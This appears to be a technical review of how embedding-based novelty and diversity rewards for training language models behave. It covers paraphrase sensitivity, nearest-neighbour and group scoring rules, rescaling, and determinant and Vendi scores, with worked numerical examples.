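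The surprise-based score also has a problem outside the benchmark, since it can be higher for sets that include garbled text. On artificial sets, with the same 3-billion-parameter model, it was 0.19 for coherent responses of several kinds and 0.41 for a mixture of coherent and garbled ones. It is useful as a second check on a trained policy, but a poor replacement for the distance in a reward.

### What paraphrasing does to the scores

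Frank and Afli had a language model reword pairs of texts that people had already rated for similarity, then checked whether each embedder's similarities still ranked the pairs in the same order as the human ratings. If an embedder responded only to meaning, rewording would not reduce its agreement with those ratings.

Frank and Afli paraphrased nine English datasets with Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, repeating the process six times per dataset, and tested five embedders. The paraphrases differed a lot from the originals, with a word-level edit distance of 0.81 (0 means identical). Four language models rated how well the meaning survived, giving average scores of 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5.

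Every embedder's average score fell, by 1.7 to 5.1 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human ranking. Scores fell for 39 of the 45 combinations of embedder and dataset. The average for all-mpnet-base-v2, which Chen and colleagues tried in a reward, dropped from 80.4 to 75.4. The largest losses were on the STS12 dataset, where Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 14.2 points and went from first place to third.

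A fall of 5 points in 80 is modest, and the overall ranking held. But these datasets mix pairs of texts that mean almost the same thing with pairs that have little in common, so their distances are widely spread. Suppose rewording can move a distance by 0.03 either way. Pairs at distances of 0.10 and 0.60 will never change places, but pairs at 0.10 and 0.12 easily can. A finished assistant's answers to one prompt are only about 0.1 apart on average, so a novelty reward compares distances close enough for wording to change their order.

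Part of the loss may be correct, because a score of 4.2 out of 5 means that the rewriting changed some of the meaning, and an embedder that registered the change would score lower. The texts are also short, at around ten words in most of the datasets. In the one dataset with long texts, which average 461 words, the scores rose by half a point on average. That dataset gives no sign that sensitivity to wording gets worse with length, but it is the only one that tests this.

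Longer texts are also harder to check for the same meaning. When Frank and Afli compared three language models' similarity ratings with people's, agreement was above 80 for texts under ten words and 64 for texts of 20 words or more. Results on short texts therefore overstate how reliably a language model can decide whether two long responses mean the same thing.

### Distance and the number of different answers

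People who want variety often care about how many different answers they get, so one alternative to distance is to group responses that say or do the same thing into equivalence classes and count the classes. As Khoriaty and colleagues point out, the benchmark NoveltyBench does this with a trained classifier whose accuracy is 79%, so when the count and the distance disagree, either could be wrong.

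The mean distance between answers can rise while the number of distinct answers falls, even if a perfect classifier does the counting. In 100 travel recommendations, Chen and colleagues' model named Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. Suppose two answers that name the same city lie 0.05 apart and two that name different cities lie 0.30 apart. Only 291 of the 4,950 pairs name different cities, so the mean distance is about 0.065. Now suppose the policy recommends Tokyo every time but varies its reasons enough that any two answers lie 0.10 apart. The mean distance rises from about 0.065 to 0.10, while the number of cities falls from two to one.

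The distances in this example are invented, but the arithmetic holds whenever one answer dominates. Mean distance gives most of its weight to pairs within the dominant class, so slight rewording there raises the mean more than a rare new answer does. A mean-distance reward would favour the policy that recommends only Tokyo.

Responses can also be compared by entailment, using a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A set counts as diverse if many pairs contradict each other. This measure can disagree sharply with embeddings. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, stories grew closer by embedding distance but stayed logically distinct.

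Both results can be right. Two stories about lonely lighthouse keepers with different names and endings can't describe the same events, but they are still the same kind of story. Contradiction is a suitable measure for tasks where answers compete, such as whether to sell a house now or wait. In fiction, almost any two texts are logically distinct, so scores on this measure have little room to improve.

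An entailment classifier should have its clearest advantage over embedding distance on negation, since "the drug lowers blood pressure" and "the drug does not lower blood pressure" share nearly every word. Tevet and Berant's datasets can't show how embeddings handle such pairs, because the opposite answers in their high-diversity sets, such as "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", also use different words.

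### Agreement across methods and within one prompt

*One Model, Many Modes*, a paper on prompting models to be more creative, has the most detailed comparison of measures. It scored each of 58,090 responses in three ways. Three open models, four datasets and five ways of sampling gave 60 conditions, with nearly 1,000 responses in each.

Novelty here means how much a response differs from ten ordinary responses by the same model to the same prompt. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, rated this from 1 to 5. The embedding score was the cosine distance from the response to the nearest of the ten, using the BGE-M3 embedder. The word-overlap score was the share of the response's words that were not in any sequence of 5 to 12 words that also appeared in one of the ten.

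| Measures compared | Averages of the 60 conditions (ρ) | Ranking of the five methods (τ) | All single responses (ρ) | Responses to the same prompt (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embedding | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Judge and word overlap | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Embedding and word overlap | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

Kendall's τ measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. Five methods make ten pairs, so a τ of 0.83 means that the judge's and the embedding's rankings differed on fewer than one pair on average. The embedding score is a good substitute for the judge when comparing how novel different training methods' responses are.

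The agreement is weaker for single responses, and the 0.79 correlation between judge and embedding is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. First, the embedding score agrees with word overlap just as closely (0.80), so at this level it follows wording as much as judged novelty. Second, one of the five methods was ordinary sampling, which also supplied the reference responses. Its outputs score near the bottom on novelty almost by definition, and that alone creates some agreement. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.70.

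The last column matters most for a reward because it compares only the ten responses that one method gave to one prompt. A small invented example shows how the overall correlation can be high while the correlation in that column is low.

| Response | Embedding distance | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response a | 0.10 | 1 |
| Prompt 1, response b | 0.12 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, response c | 0.14 | 1 |
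| Prompt 2, response a | 0.40 | 4 |
| Prompt 2, response b | 0.42 | 5 |
| Prompt 2, response c | 0.44 | 4 |

Across all six responses, ρ is 0.79, but within either prompt it is zero. Both measures rate the responses to prompt 2 as more novel, but they differ on which response to a given prompt is the most novel.

GRPO never uses the agreement between prompts. If all three responses to prompt 1 are correct and the trainer adds novelty before normalising, the advantages of responses a, b and c are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Training then reinforces response c most, although the judge gave it the lowest score, and does not reinforce response b, which the judge rated highest. Adding novelty after normalisation changes the size of the advantages, but response c still gets the largest.

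Real data lie between this example and perfect agreement. If scores followed a bell-shaped joint distribution with no ties, the judge and the embedding would put about 63% of pairs in the same order at a ρ of 0.38 and about 80% at a ρ of 0.79, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages are only a rough guide because five-point ratings contain many ties.

Some of the disagreement could be noise in the judge's ratings. *One Model, Many Modes* argues against this because each measure gave nearly the same results on random halves of the prompts. But that check compared averages over hundreds of responses, in which errors on single responses cancel out, so it shows little about whether a single rating is reliable.

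Five language models scored the same 950 responses. When comparing two responses to the same prompt, any two of these judges gave directly opposite preferences on novelty in only 1.5% to 6.1% of cases, which suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. But the judges may share the same mistakes, and the paper includes no human ratings, so its correlations show agreement between automatic measures and don't establish which one is right.

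Changing the embedder doesn't solve the problem. With ordinary sampling excluded, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and all-mpnet-base-v2 correlated with the judge about as well as BGE-M3 did, with ρ between 0.68 and 0.70 across responses. The three embedders correlated much more closely with each other, at 0.91 to 0.94, so their differences from the judge are mostly shared. This limits the value of a second general-purpose embedder as a check on a trained policy, since it will tend to score the same responses highly.

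The distance tracks the judge's ratings more consistently for whole sets than for single responses. The judge also rated the diversity of each set of ten, and its ratings correlated with the mean pairwise distance at ρ = 0.57 when the five methods' sets for the same prompt were compared, about the same as across all prompts (0.55). This gives some support to rewards that score a group as a unit. But the sets came from very different sampling methods, and successive groups from one policy differ much less. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is also a weaker reference for diversity, because it agreed poorly with the other four judges and gave higher scores than they did.

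Embedding distance and the judge's novelty score can both be high for poor responses. One of the five methods, verbalized sampling, asks the model to list several candidate answers with estimated probabilities. On one of the creative-writing datasets, the smallest model's answers under this method received 4.5 out of 5 for novelty from the judge and 1.1 for quality. The same method had the highest embedding novelty on every model and dataset. Text that fails the task is usually far from text that does it, so a large distance is partly a sign of failure.

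The harm a within-prompt correlation of 0.38 does to training depends on where the errors come from. Random errors matter less than they seem to, because they push the policy in different directions at different steps and largely cancel over thousands of groups, while the weak signal accumulates. Consistent errors also accumulate, so if unusual wording reliably adds a little distance, the reward favors it in every group.

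## Scoring one response against earlier ones

The rule that combines a response's distances to earlier responses into one score affects what the policy learns. Two rules can rank the same responses in opposite orders, even with the same embedder and reference set.

If φ(x) is the embedding of response x, scaled to length one, then the cosine similarity of two responses x and x′ is φ(x) · φ(x′).

### Averaging over the whole history

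Hong and colleagues add up a new text's similarities to every text the policy has generated since training began, and reverse the sign:

B(x) = −Σ φ(x) · φ(x′), summed over all earlier texts x′

The sum grows with the number of earlier texts. A text with a mean similarity of 0.10 to 10,000 earlier texts scores −1,000, which would far outweigh a quality reward between 0 and 1 unless the novelty score had a tiny weight. Dividing by n, the number of earlier texts, keeps the score between −1 and 1 and doesn't change which of several responses scores highest. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Hong and colleagues' reward in this averaged form.

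The mean similarity to many texts equals the similarity to their mean vector:

(1/n) Σ φ(x) · φ(x′) = φ(x) · c, where c is the average of all earlier embeddings

The reward takes little memory and compute because the trainer can store the running mean c instead of all n earlier embeddings. But the score depends only on where a response lies relative to c, so a response with a hundred copies in the history can score the same as one with none. The highest score always goes to text whose embedding points as far as possible from c, and c moves slowly because each new text shifts it only 1/(n + 1) of the way toward that text's embedding.

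### Why a long history goes stale

Suppose the history holds 10,000 texts, and an ordinary response has a mean similarity of 0.40 to them while an unusual one has 0.10. If the policy repeats the unusual response 100 times, its mean similarity rises to (10,000 × 0.10 + 100 × 1) / 10,100, or 0.109. The ordinary response is then at 0.397, so the unusual one still scores far better. The policy would have to repeat it about 3,300 times before the two scores were equal. With only 100 texts in the history, about 33 repeats would be enough. The number of repeats needed grows in proportion to the history, so the reward gets worse at discouraging repetition the longer training runs.

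Zhao and colleagues name this problem and propose averaging over only the k most similar earlier texts:

B(x) = −(1/k) Σ φ(x) · φ(x′), summed over the k nearest earlier texts

They use k = 16. Suppose the 16 texts nearest to the outlier each have a similarity of 0.30 to it. The table shows what happens to the outlier as the policy repeats it.

| Earlier repeats of the outlier | Mean similarity to the whole history | Mean similarity to the 16 nearest |
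|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.101 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.109 | 1.00 |

After 16 repeats of the outlier, all 16 of its nearest neighbours are copies and its score is as low as it can be. If the ordinary response's 16 nearest neighbours have a similarity of 0.90 to it, the outlier loses its advantage after 14 repeats, regardless of the history's length.

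Zhao and colleagues found evidence of the problem in practice by projecting the embeddings from training onto two dimensions. The texts from Hong and colleagues' method moved mostly in one direction, while those from the nearest-neighbour version spread more evenly. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, though two dimensions show only part of an embedding space that has hundreds of them.

The word-overlap reward that Hong and colleagues use alongside the embedding term doesn't lose sensitivity to repetition in the same way. Zhao and colleagues point out that it compares each word sequence with the earlier text that matches it best, so a single earlier copy is enough to lower the reward.

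### How much the neighbours helped

Zhao and colleagues trained three versions of their method that differ only in the number of neighbours, with three runs of each. Mean distance is the average cosine distance between the generated texts. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different items a set contains, and they compute it once from embeddings and once from word sequences. Higher values mean more varied text in every column.

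| Neighbours in the reward | Mean distance | Vendi, embeddings | Vendi, word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.123 ± 0.012 | 0.964 ± 0.014 |
| All | 0.411 ± 0.012 | 0.117 ± 0.009 | 0.896 ± 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.388 ± 0.013 | 0.113 ± 0.001 | 0.899 ± 0.071 |

The version that averages over the whole history has the largest mean distance, as expected, since it rewards nearly that quantity. Both Vendi scores are highest with 16 neighbours. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 16 is the best choice overall, but its range overlaps the other setting's in every comparison, so three runs can't establish the order.

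Most of the gain Zhao and colleagues made over Hong and colleagues came from no longer rewarding quality beyond a set threshold, which leaves the policy freer to vary its texts. At about the same success rate, the older method had an embedding Vendi score of 0.084, compared with 0.117 for the new method with the whole history and 0.123 with 16 neighbours. When Zhao and colleagues instead added the 16 neighbours to the older method and changed nothing else, its Vendi score was 0.102, compared with 0.083 for the closest comparison run, which had a slightly lower success rate. The neighbours therefore appear to help more when the rest of the reward is weaker.

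The stale-history argument is arithmetically sound, but the experiments support it only modestly. A short run may not build up enough history for the problem to matter.

Nearest-neighbour scoring requires the trainer to keep every embedding. At 384 four-byte numbers each, a million embeddings take about 1.5 gigabytes, which is manageable. A less obvious problem arises when a prompt has few good answers. If there are five, then once the history holds 16 copies of each, all five get the worst possible score, and the reward favours a sixth answer even if it is poor. This hardly matters in red-teaming, where the aim is to find as many different texts as possible over the whole run. But if an assistant should offer varied answers each time someone asks, repeating one from last week is fine, and comparing each response with its own group works better.

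### Near-copies and answers in the middle

When k is 1, the score depends only on the single most similar text:

B(x) = 1 − max φ(x) · φ(x′)

Hu and colleagues reward a response by its distance from the nearest text in the reference set. One near-copy in the set therefore removes almost the whole reward, however different the other texts are. A response with one copy in the set scores the same as a response with twenty, so the reward gives no incentive to move from a very crowded answer to a slightly crowded one. Because it depends on a single distance, the reward is also more sensitive to the embedder's errors than an average over several distances would be.

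The mean has the opposite weakness, because it can penalise a distinct answer that lies between two others. Suppose a problem has three correct approaches, X, Y and Z. X and Z are 0.40 apart, and Y lies between them, 0.15 from each. If half the earlier responses use X and half use Z, a new X response has a mean distance of about 0.20 from them. A response using Y has a mean distance of only 0.15, so it scores lower than another copy of X. Under the nearest-text rule, the Y response scores 0.15 and the copy of X scores about 0.

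*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a small reward for mean pairwise distance makes the best possible policy use every correct approach, while a reward for correctness alone allows it to use only one. The proof assumes that any two different approaches are equally far apart, which is not true of X, Y and Z in the example above. The mean distance between two random responses is 0.156 for a policy that splits evenly among all three and 0.20 for one that splits evenly between X and Z, and the policy that maximises the mean never uses Y.

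Zhou and colleagues' training method, EVOL-RL, combines the mean with the highest similarity. It trains a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The policy writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the trainer treats the most common final answer as correct. A random 32 of the solutions then go into the update. This puts each solution in one of two camps, the majority or the minority. Its novelty is

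u = 1 − [α · s̄ + (1 − α) · h]

where s̄ is the mean similarity to the other solutions in its own camp, h is the highest similarity to any other solution in the group, and α is 0.5 by default. The s̄ term lowers the score of a solution that follows the common pattern, and the h term lowers the score of a near-copy.

For the responses A, B and C, whose similarities are 0.9 for A and B and 0.3 for either with C, the three rules give these scores if all three share a camp:

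| Response | Mean distance | Distance to the most similar | EVOL-RL, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Zhou and colleagues varied α and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition. The rate was 39.8% with the highest similarity alone, 41.4% with the mean alone and 43.2% with the equal mixture, compared with 27.0% without a novelty term. The test has 30 problems, so the 3.4-point gap between the best and worst formulas amounts to about one problem. Replacing the embedder with one from another company gave 39.7%, a change of about the same size. In this setting, adding a novelty term raised the rate far more than the choice of formula did.

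### Distance from the centre of a group

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, train models to play characters in conversation. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. The trainer divides them into subgroups, averages the embeddings in each subgroup to find its centre, and measures how far each response lies from that centre:

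d_i = ‖e_i − (1/M) Σ e_j‖, summed over the M responses in the subgroup

Here e_i is the embedding of response i. The formula looks different from a mean distance, but for vectors of length one it produces the same ranking. If s̄_i is the mean similarity of response i to the others in its subgroup, then

d_i² = 1 + ‖centre‖² − (2/M) · [1 + (M − 1) · s̄_i]

Only s̄_i differs between members, so the response farthest from the centre is always the one least similar to the others on average. For A, B and C the distances are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.77, in the same order as their mean distances. The rule therefore has the same weakness as the mean distance with answers in the middle. It also can't separate two tight clusters of equal size. If a subgroup of four contains two copies of one answer and two of another, all four lie equally far from the centre and earn the same score.

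The trainer combines the distance reward with a judgement of quality. A judge model compares each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and the trainer discards the pair if the two verdicts disagree. On a 3-billion-parameter model, adding the distance reward raised the average number of response clusters per prompt from 1.84 to 2.27. The untrained model had 3.28, so the reward recovered part of the variety lost in training. Scores for staying in character barely changed (4.97 without the reward, 4.99 with it), but scores for the basic soundness of the answers fell from 2.81 to 2.60 out of 5. The cluster count also comes from embeddings, so it is not an independent check on the reward.

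### Rescaling and the minimum spread

Raw distances between answers to one prompt are often small and vary in size from prompt to prompt. Cao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both rescale them within each group (a subgroup for one, a camp for the other), so that the least novel response gets 0 and the most novel gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Rescaling the distances within each group to run from 0 to 1 makes one reward weight suitable for all prompts. But the scores then no longer depend on whether the differences were large or trivial. Four responses with distances of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013 get scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and so do four with distances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40.

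Suppose two of the four responses are correct, with quality 1, and two are wrong, with quality 0. The trainer adds the novelty reward to quality with a weight of 1 before GRPO normalises the total.

| Response | Quality | Distance | Advantage with raw distance | Advantage with rescaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.013 | +1.00 | +1.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.011 | −1.00 | −1.07 |
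| 4 | 0 | 0.012 | −1.00 | −0.53 |

With raw distances, training reinforces both correct responses equally, but with rescaled distances, response 1 gets no reinforcement. The two responses' distances differ by only 0.003, which could come from a comma.

Rescaling can also magnify a flaw in the scoring formula. For example, suppose a group of five responses contains two near-copies, P1 and P2, with a similarity of 0.95, and three moderately different responses, Q1, Q2 and Q3, with a similarity of 0.60 to one another. Each P has a similarity of 0.20 to each Q. The mean distance is 0.6125 for the P responses and 0.600 for the Q responses, a difference of about 2%, but after rescaling the P responses get 1 and the Q responses get 0. If the score is instead the distance to the most similar response, the P responses score 0.05 and the Q responses 0.40, so after rescaling the P responses get 0 and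 the Q responses get 1.

Cao and colleagues set a minimum spread, η, to avoid rewarding trivial differences. If the highest and lowest distances in a subgroup differ by less than η, every response in it gets a diversity reward of zero. In the P and Q example, treated as one subgroup, the distances from the centre are about 0.704 and 0.690, so any η above 0.015 would set both rewards to zero and prevent the perverse result. Cao and colleagues don't report the value they used. A designer could estimate one by having a model reword a single response several times, computing the distances within that set, and setting η somewhat above their spread.

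The threshold removes the reward when variety is lowest, because a policy that has collapsed onto one answer produces groups with almost no spread. Dividing by the larger of the actual spread and a fixed floor would avoid this. With a floor of 0.05, the distances of 0.010 to 0.013 would become scores from 0 to 0.06, so small differences would earn a small reward instead of a full one or none.

The floor doesn't help if the trainer adds novelty before GRPO normalises and all the responses have equal quality, because GRPO then rescales the small novelty differences back to full size.

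EVOL-RL has no minimum spread. It adds a constant of about 0.00000001 to the divisor, which prevents division by zero but leaves a spread of 0.003 fully magnified. Instead, its reward formula ensures that a majority solution always scores higher than a minority one, however novel each is. With ũ for the rescaled novelty, a majority solution earns 0.5 + 0.5ũ, a minority solution earns −1 + 0.5ũ, and a response without a valid answer earns −1.

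When only one solution disagrees with the majority, its score is both the highest and the lowest in its group, so ũ is 0 and its reward is −1, the same as for an invalid response. Zhou and colleagues want to keep rare alternatives available in case the majority is wrong, but the published formula doesn't reward the rarest alternative for being different.

They also tested how strong the novelty term should be by replacing the factor 0.5 in front of ũ with other values, called β. The table shows how often one attempt solved a MATH test problem and how often at least one of 16 attempts solved a 2024 AIME problem.

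| β | MATH, one attempt | AIME 2024, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| 1.0 | 77.4% | 35.7% |
| 1.5 | 59.6% | 24.0% |
| 2.0 | 36.4% | 16.4% |

At β = 1.5 the most novel minority solution earns as much as the least novel majority one, and above that the ranges overlap. Accuracy falls sharply from that point, but it has already begun to fall at β = 1.0, where every majority solution still earns more than every minority one. Keeping majority solutions ahead is therefore not enough to preserve accuracy, and the size of the novelty differences within each group also matters.

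A result from Cao and colleagues may have a similar cause. When they replaced the pairwise judgements with a separate score for each response and kept the diversity reward, the number of clusters rose to 7.67 and the score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. The judge for their ordinary GRPO runs gives whole-number scores from 0 to 5, so ties must be common, and in a tied group only the diversity reward varies. With pairwise judgements, each pair that counts always has a winner and a loser. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop more generally to the loss of a stabilising signal.

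### Counting what passes a threshold

*SD-E²* takes the strategies in a response in order of appearance and checks each against those already counted, using its similarity threshold of 0.80. It multiplies the number of strategies that pass, U, by the mean distance between all the strategies, D, and caps the result:

reward = min(cap, ρ · U · D)

The growth rate ρ is between 0.05 and 0.2, and the cap is between 0.3 and 0.7. If any strategy reaches the correct answer, a fixed bonus of 1 replaces this reward. A correct answer therefore always earns more than exploration, and adding strategies after finding it does not increase the reward.

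A response might contain three strategies, A, B and C. A and C count toward U, but B does not because its similarity to A is 0.9, so U is 2. The mean distance D is 0.5, so the score U · D is 1.0. Without B, U would still be 2 but D would be 0.7, giving a score of 1.4. The near-copy therefore lowers the score, as intended.

The product U · D can be higher for one strategy than for two or three distinct ones. *SD-E²* sets D to 1 when a response contains only one strategy, so a single strategy gets U · D = 1. Two strategies with a similarity of 0.70 both pass the threshold but get 2 × 0.30 = 0.60. At that similarity, a response needs four distinct strategies to score above 1. Strategies for the same problem tend to have high similarities, so this could discourage a policy from trying a second approach. A separate format reward, which rises with the number of strategies, may offset the effect.

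The count also depends on order. Suppose strategy Y has a similarity of 0.85 to both X and Z, while X and Z have a similarity of 0.60 to each other. In the order X, Y, Z, the count is 2, because Y is too close to X but Z is not. In the order Y, X, Z, it is 1, because both later strategies are too close to Y.

A bare threshold also gives the same credit to a text just below it, at a similarity of 0.79, as to one far below it, at 0.20. A policy can therefore earn the full count by changing each text just enough to fall below the threshold. The factor D reduces this problem in *SD-E²* because strategies that barely differ have a low mean distance.

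The best evidence for the design is a comparison with a version that counted strategies without measuring their similarity. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 82.0% accuracy and wrote 9.8 strategies per problem with *SD-E²*, compared with 80.5% and 5.7 with simple counting. The 95% intervals for accuracy overlap, so the embeddings may have contributed little to accuracy.

### Weighting preference pairs

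All of these rules score responses as the policy writes them. Embedding distance can also be used in offline training, where the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs in which people or a model have marked the better one. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung et al., 2025) weights such pairs by embedding distance.

Preference training usually minimises a loss of the form −log σ(z) for each pair. Here z measures how much training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The simplest way to bring in distance is to multiply by a weight w:

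loss = −w · log σ(z)

where w is the mean distance from the preferred response to the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose one pair has a preferred story with w = 0.10 and another has one with w = 0.40. At the same z, the second pair moves the policy four times as strongly. The policy learns most from stories that are both good and unusual.

Since the responses don't change during training, the distances don't become outdated, and the policy can't raise them by altering its own text. However, the method can't reward a kind of story that isn't already in the collection. Errors in the embedder also carry over into the weights, so a preferred story that is far from the rest only because of its format gets the same boost as one with a new idea.

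### The formulas compared

Among the experiments, only Zhao and colleagues' comparison of 16, all or one neighbour and Zhou and colleagues' test of α compare formulas while holding the rest of the method fixed. In both, the differences are small enough to be noise. The choice of formula therefore depends mostly on how the formulas behave mathematically and on the purpose of the reward. Scoring against the nearest neighbours in a long memory best suits a run that should keep finding new texts. For varied answers to one prompt, a within-group score that includes the highest similarity avoids rewarding near-copies, and either a minimum spread or unscaled distances prevent trivial differences from counting in full.

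| Rule | Used by | A response scores high when | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sum or mean of similarities to the whole history | Hong and colleagues | it points away from the average of all earlier texts | One outlier stays profitable for thousands of repeats |
| Mean similarity to the k nearest texts | Zhao and colleagues | few earlier texts lie close to it | Good answers run out when a prompt has only a few |
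| Similarity to the closest text | Hu and colleagues | no single text is close to it | One chance match removes the reward, and the number of copies has no effect |
| Mix of mean and highest similarity, rescaled | Zhou and colleagues | it differs from its own camp and has no near-copy | Trivial differences count in full, and a lone dissenter gets the lowest reward |
| Distance from the subgroup's centre, rescaled, with a minimum spread | Cao and colleagues | it lies at the edge of its subgroup | Answers in the middle lose out, and the reward vanishes when the policy has collapsed |
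| Count under a similarity threshold, times mean distance | *SD-E²* | it contains many strategies that are far apart | The count depends on order, and one strategy can outscore two or three |
| Distance as a weight on preference pairs | Chung and colleagues | people or a model preferred it and it is unusual in the collection | It can't reward anything outside the collection |

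## Scoring a group of responses together

A group score measures the variety of a whole set of responses, and the trainer divides that score among them. Scoring the set can change which groups get the highest reward, because responses can be far apart on average and still include only a few different answers.

### Why the mean distance is not enough

Suppose a policy samples two groups of four responses to the same prompt. The first group contains two copies each of two answers, which are 0.40 apart in embedding distance. The second contains four different answers, each 0.25 from the others. In the first group, four pairs are 0.40 apart and two are at zero, so the mean distance is 0.267, compared with 0.25 for the second group. A reward based on mean distance therefore scores the group with two distinct answers higher than the group with four.

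Chen and colleagues designed their score to avoid this clustering problem. It arises because the mean distance depends only on the sum of the embeddings. For k vectors of length one,

mean distance = 1 − (‖v₁ + … + v_k‖² − k) / (k(k − 1))

Two groups whose vectors add up to the same length therefore get the same score, even if one of them is full of duplicates.

### The Gram matrix and its determinant

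The Gram matrix L has one row and one column for each response. The entry in row i and column j is the similarity of responses i and j. For the example responses A, B and C, it is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The determinant of this matrix is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the embeddings. For two responses with similarity s, the box is a parallelogram and the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for embeddings at right angles and 0 for copies. Adding a near-copy flattens the box, so adding B to A and C reduces the determinant from 0.91 to 0.17.

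The idea comes from determinantal point processes, probability models that pick sets of items with probability proportional to such a determinant, so varied sets are more likely. DQO, Chen and colleagues' method, rewards the logarithm of the determinant, multiplied by a weight α. If two responses are identical, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, however varied the others are. Near-copies produce very large negative values, which destabilise training unless α is chosen very carefully.

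They therefore add the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and use log det(L + I). For k responses, det(L + I) ranges from 1 + k, when all are identical, to 2^k, when all their embeddings are at right angles, so its logarithm is always finite. For four responses, the range is 5 to 16.

The Vendi score, which Zhao and colleagues used as a metric, comes from the same matrix. The Gram matrix of k unit vectors has k eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much of the group lies along each of k perpendicular directions. They add up to k. Writing p_i for eigenvalue i divided by k,

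Vendi score = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The score is 1 when all responses are identical and k when all their embeddings are at right angles, so it works as an effective number of different responses. Zhao and colleagues report values below 1, so they presumably rescaled the score, for example by dividing by the number of texts.

The determinant det(L + I) is the product of one plus each eigenvalue. For example, two pairs of identical vectors, with the pairs at right angles to each other, have eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the determinant is 3 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 9. The nonzero shares p are 0.5 and 0.5, which give a Vendi score of 2. The table compares five arrangements of four unit vectors.

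| Arrangement | Mean cosine distance | det(L + I) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Two pairs of copies, at right angles | 0.667 | 9 | 2 |
| Two pairs of copies, pointing in opposite directions | 1.333 | 5 | 1 |
| Corners of a regular tetrahedron | 1.333 | 12.7 | 3 |
| All at right angles | 1 | 16 | 4 |

The opposite pairs tie with the tetrahedron on mean distance because the vectors in both arrangements sum to zero, which gives the largest mean distance four vectors can have. The opposite pairs contain only two distinct answers, though, while the tetrahedron contains four. The determinant and the Vendi score clearly separate the two arrangements.

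Both have their own weakness because they give opposite pairs the same score as four identical responses. Vectors that point in opposite directions lie on one line, and a box with all its edges on one line has no volume. Chen and colleagues also tried a Gaussian similarity, which for unit vectors equals exp(−cosine distance). It gives opposite vectors a similarity of 0.14 instead of −1, so they would count as different. This made little difference in training. On Dolly, the Gaussian version had a distinct-4 of 0.72 and a quality of 6.45, compared with 0.69 and 6.56 for the ordinary version.

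This hardly matters in practice because sentence embeddings seldom point in opposite directions, least of all for answers to one prompt, which crowd together.

The clustering problem does appear at realistic distances, as in the two groups at the start of this section. The determinant ranks them correctly, with 7.6 for the two pairs of copies and 8.3 for the four different answers. The Vendi scores are 1.6 and 2.0, respectively.

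The determinant's advantage over mean distance nearly disappears when answers are close together, as an assistant's usually are. If four different answers are each 0.10 from the others, two pairs of identical answers match their mean distance once the pairs are 0.15 apart, and match their determinant at 0.17. If the four answers are at least 0.30 apart, two pairs of identical answers can't match their determinant at any distance. The determinant therefore discourages clustering best when the policy's answers still vary somewhat.

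### Credit for each response

Training needs a reward for each response. If every response received the whole group's score, its update would depend mostly on what the other responses happened to be, and the noise would grow with the group. Chen and colleagues pay each response its marginal contribution, the amount by which the group's score falls when that response is removed:

credit_i = log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

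Here L₋ᵢ is the Gram matrix without the row and column of response i. Subtracting the score of the other responses doesn't bias the update, because that score doesn't depend on response i.

For A, B and C, det(L + I) is 6.18. Without C it is 3.19, so C's credit is log(6.18 / 3.19) = 0.66. Without A it is 3.91, so A's credit is 0.46, and B's is the same. A and B, which are near-copies of each other, each get about 70% of C's credit, compared with 57% under the mean distance. The determinant penalizes whole groups that collapse into clusters more than the mean distance does, but in this example it penalizes a single near-copy less.

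Chen and colleagues prove that the credit always lies between 0 and log(1 + k), which keeps it stable as groups grow. For unit vectors, the range narrows to between log(1 + 1/k) and log 2. With four responses, the credit is 0.22 for each response if all four are identical, and 0.69 for a response at right angles to the other three.

A smaller weight on the identity matrix makes the score penalize near-copies more. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the credits become −1.02 for A and B and +0.01 for C, so the gap between C and the other two grows from 0.20 to 1.03. Two pairs of copies would then have to be 0.41 apart, instead of 0.17, to score as high as four answers that are 0.10 apart.

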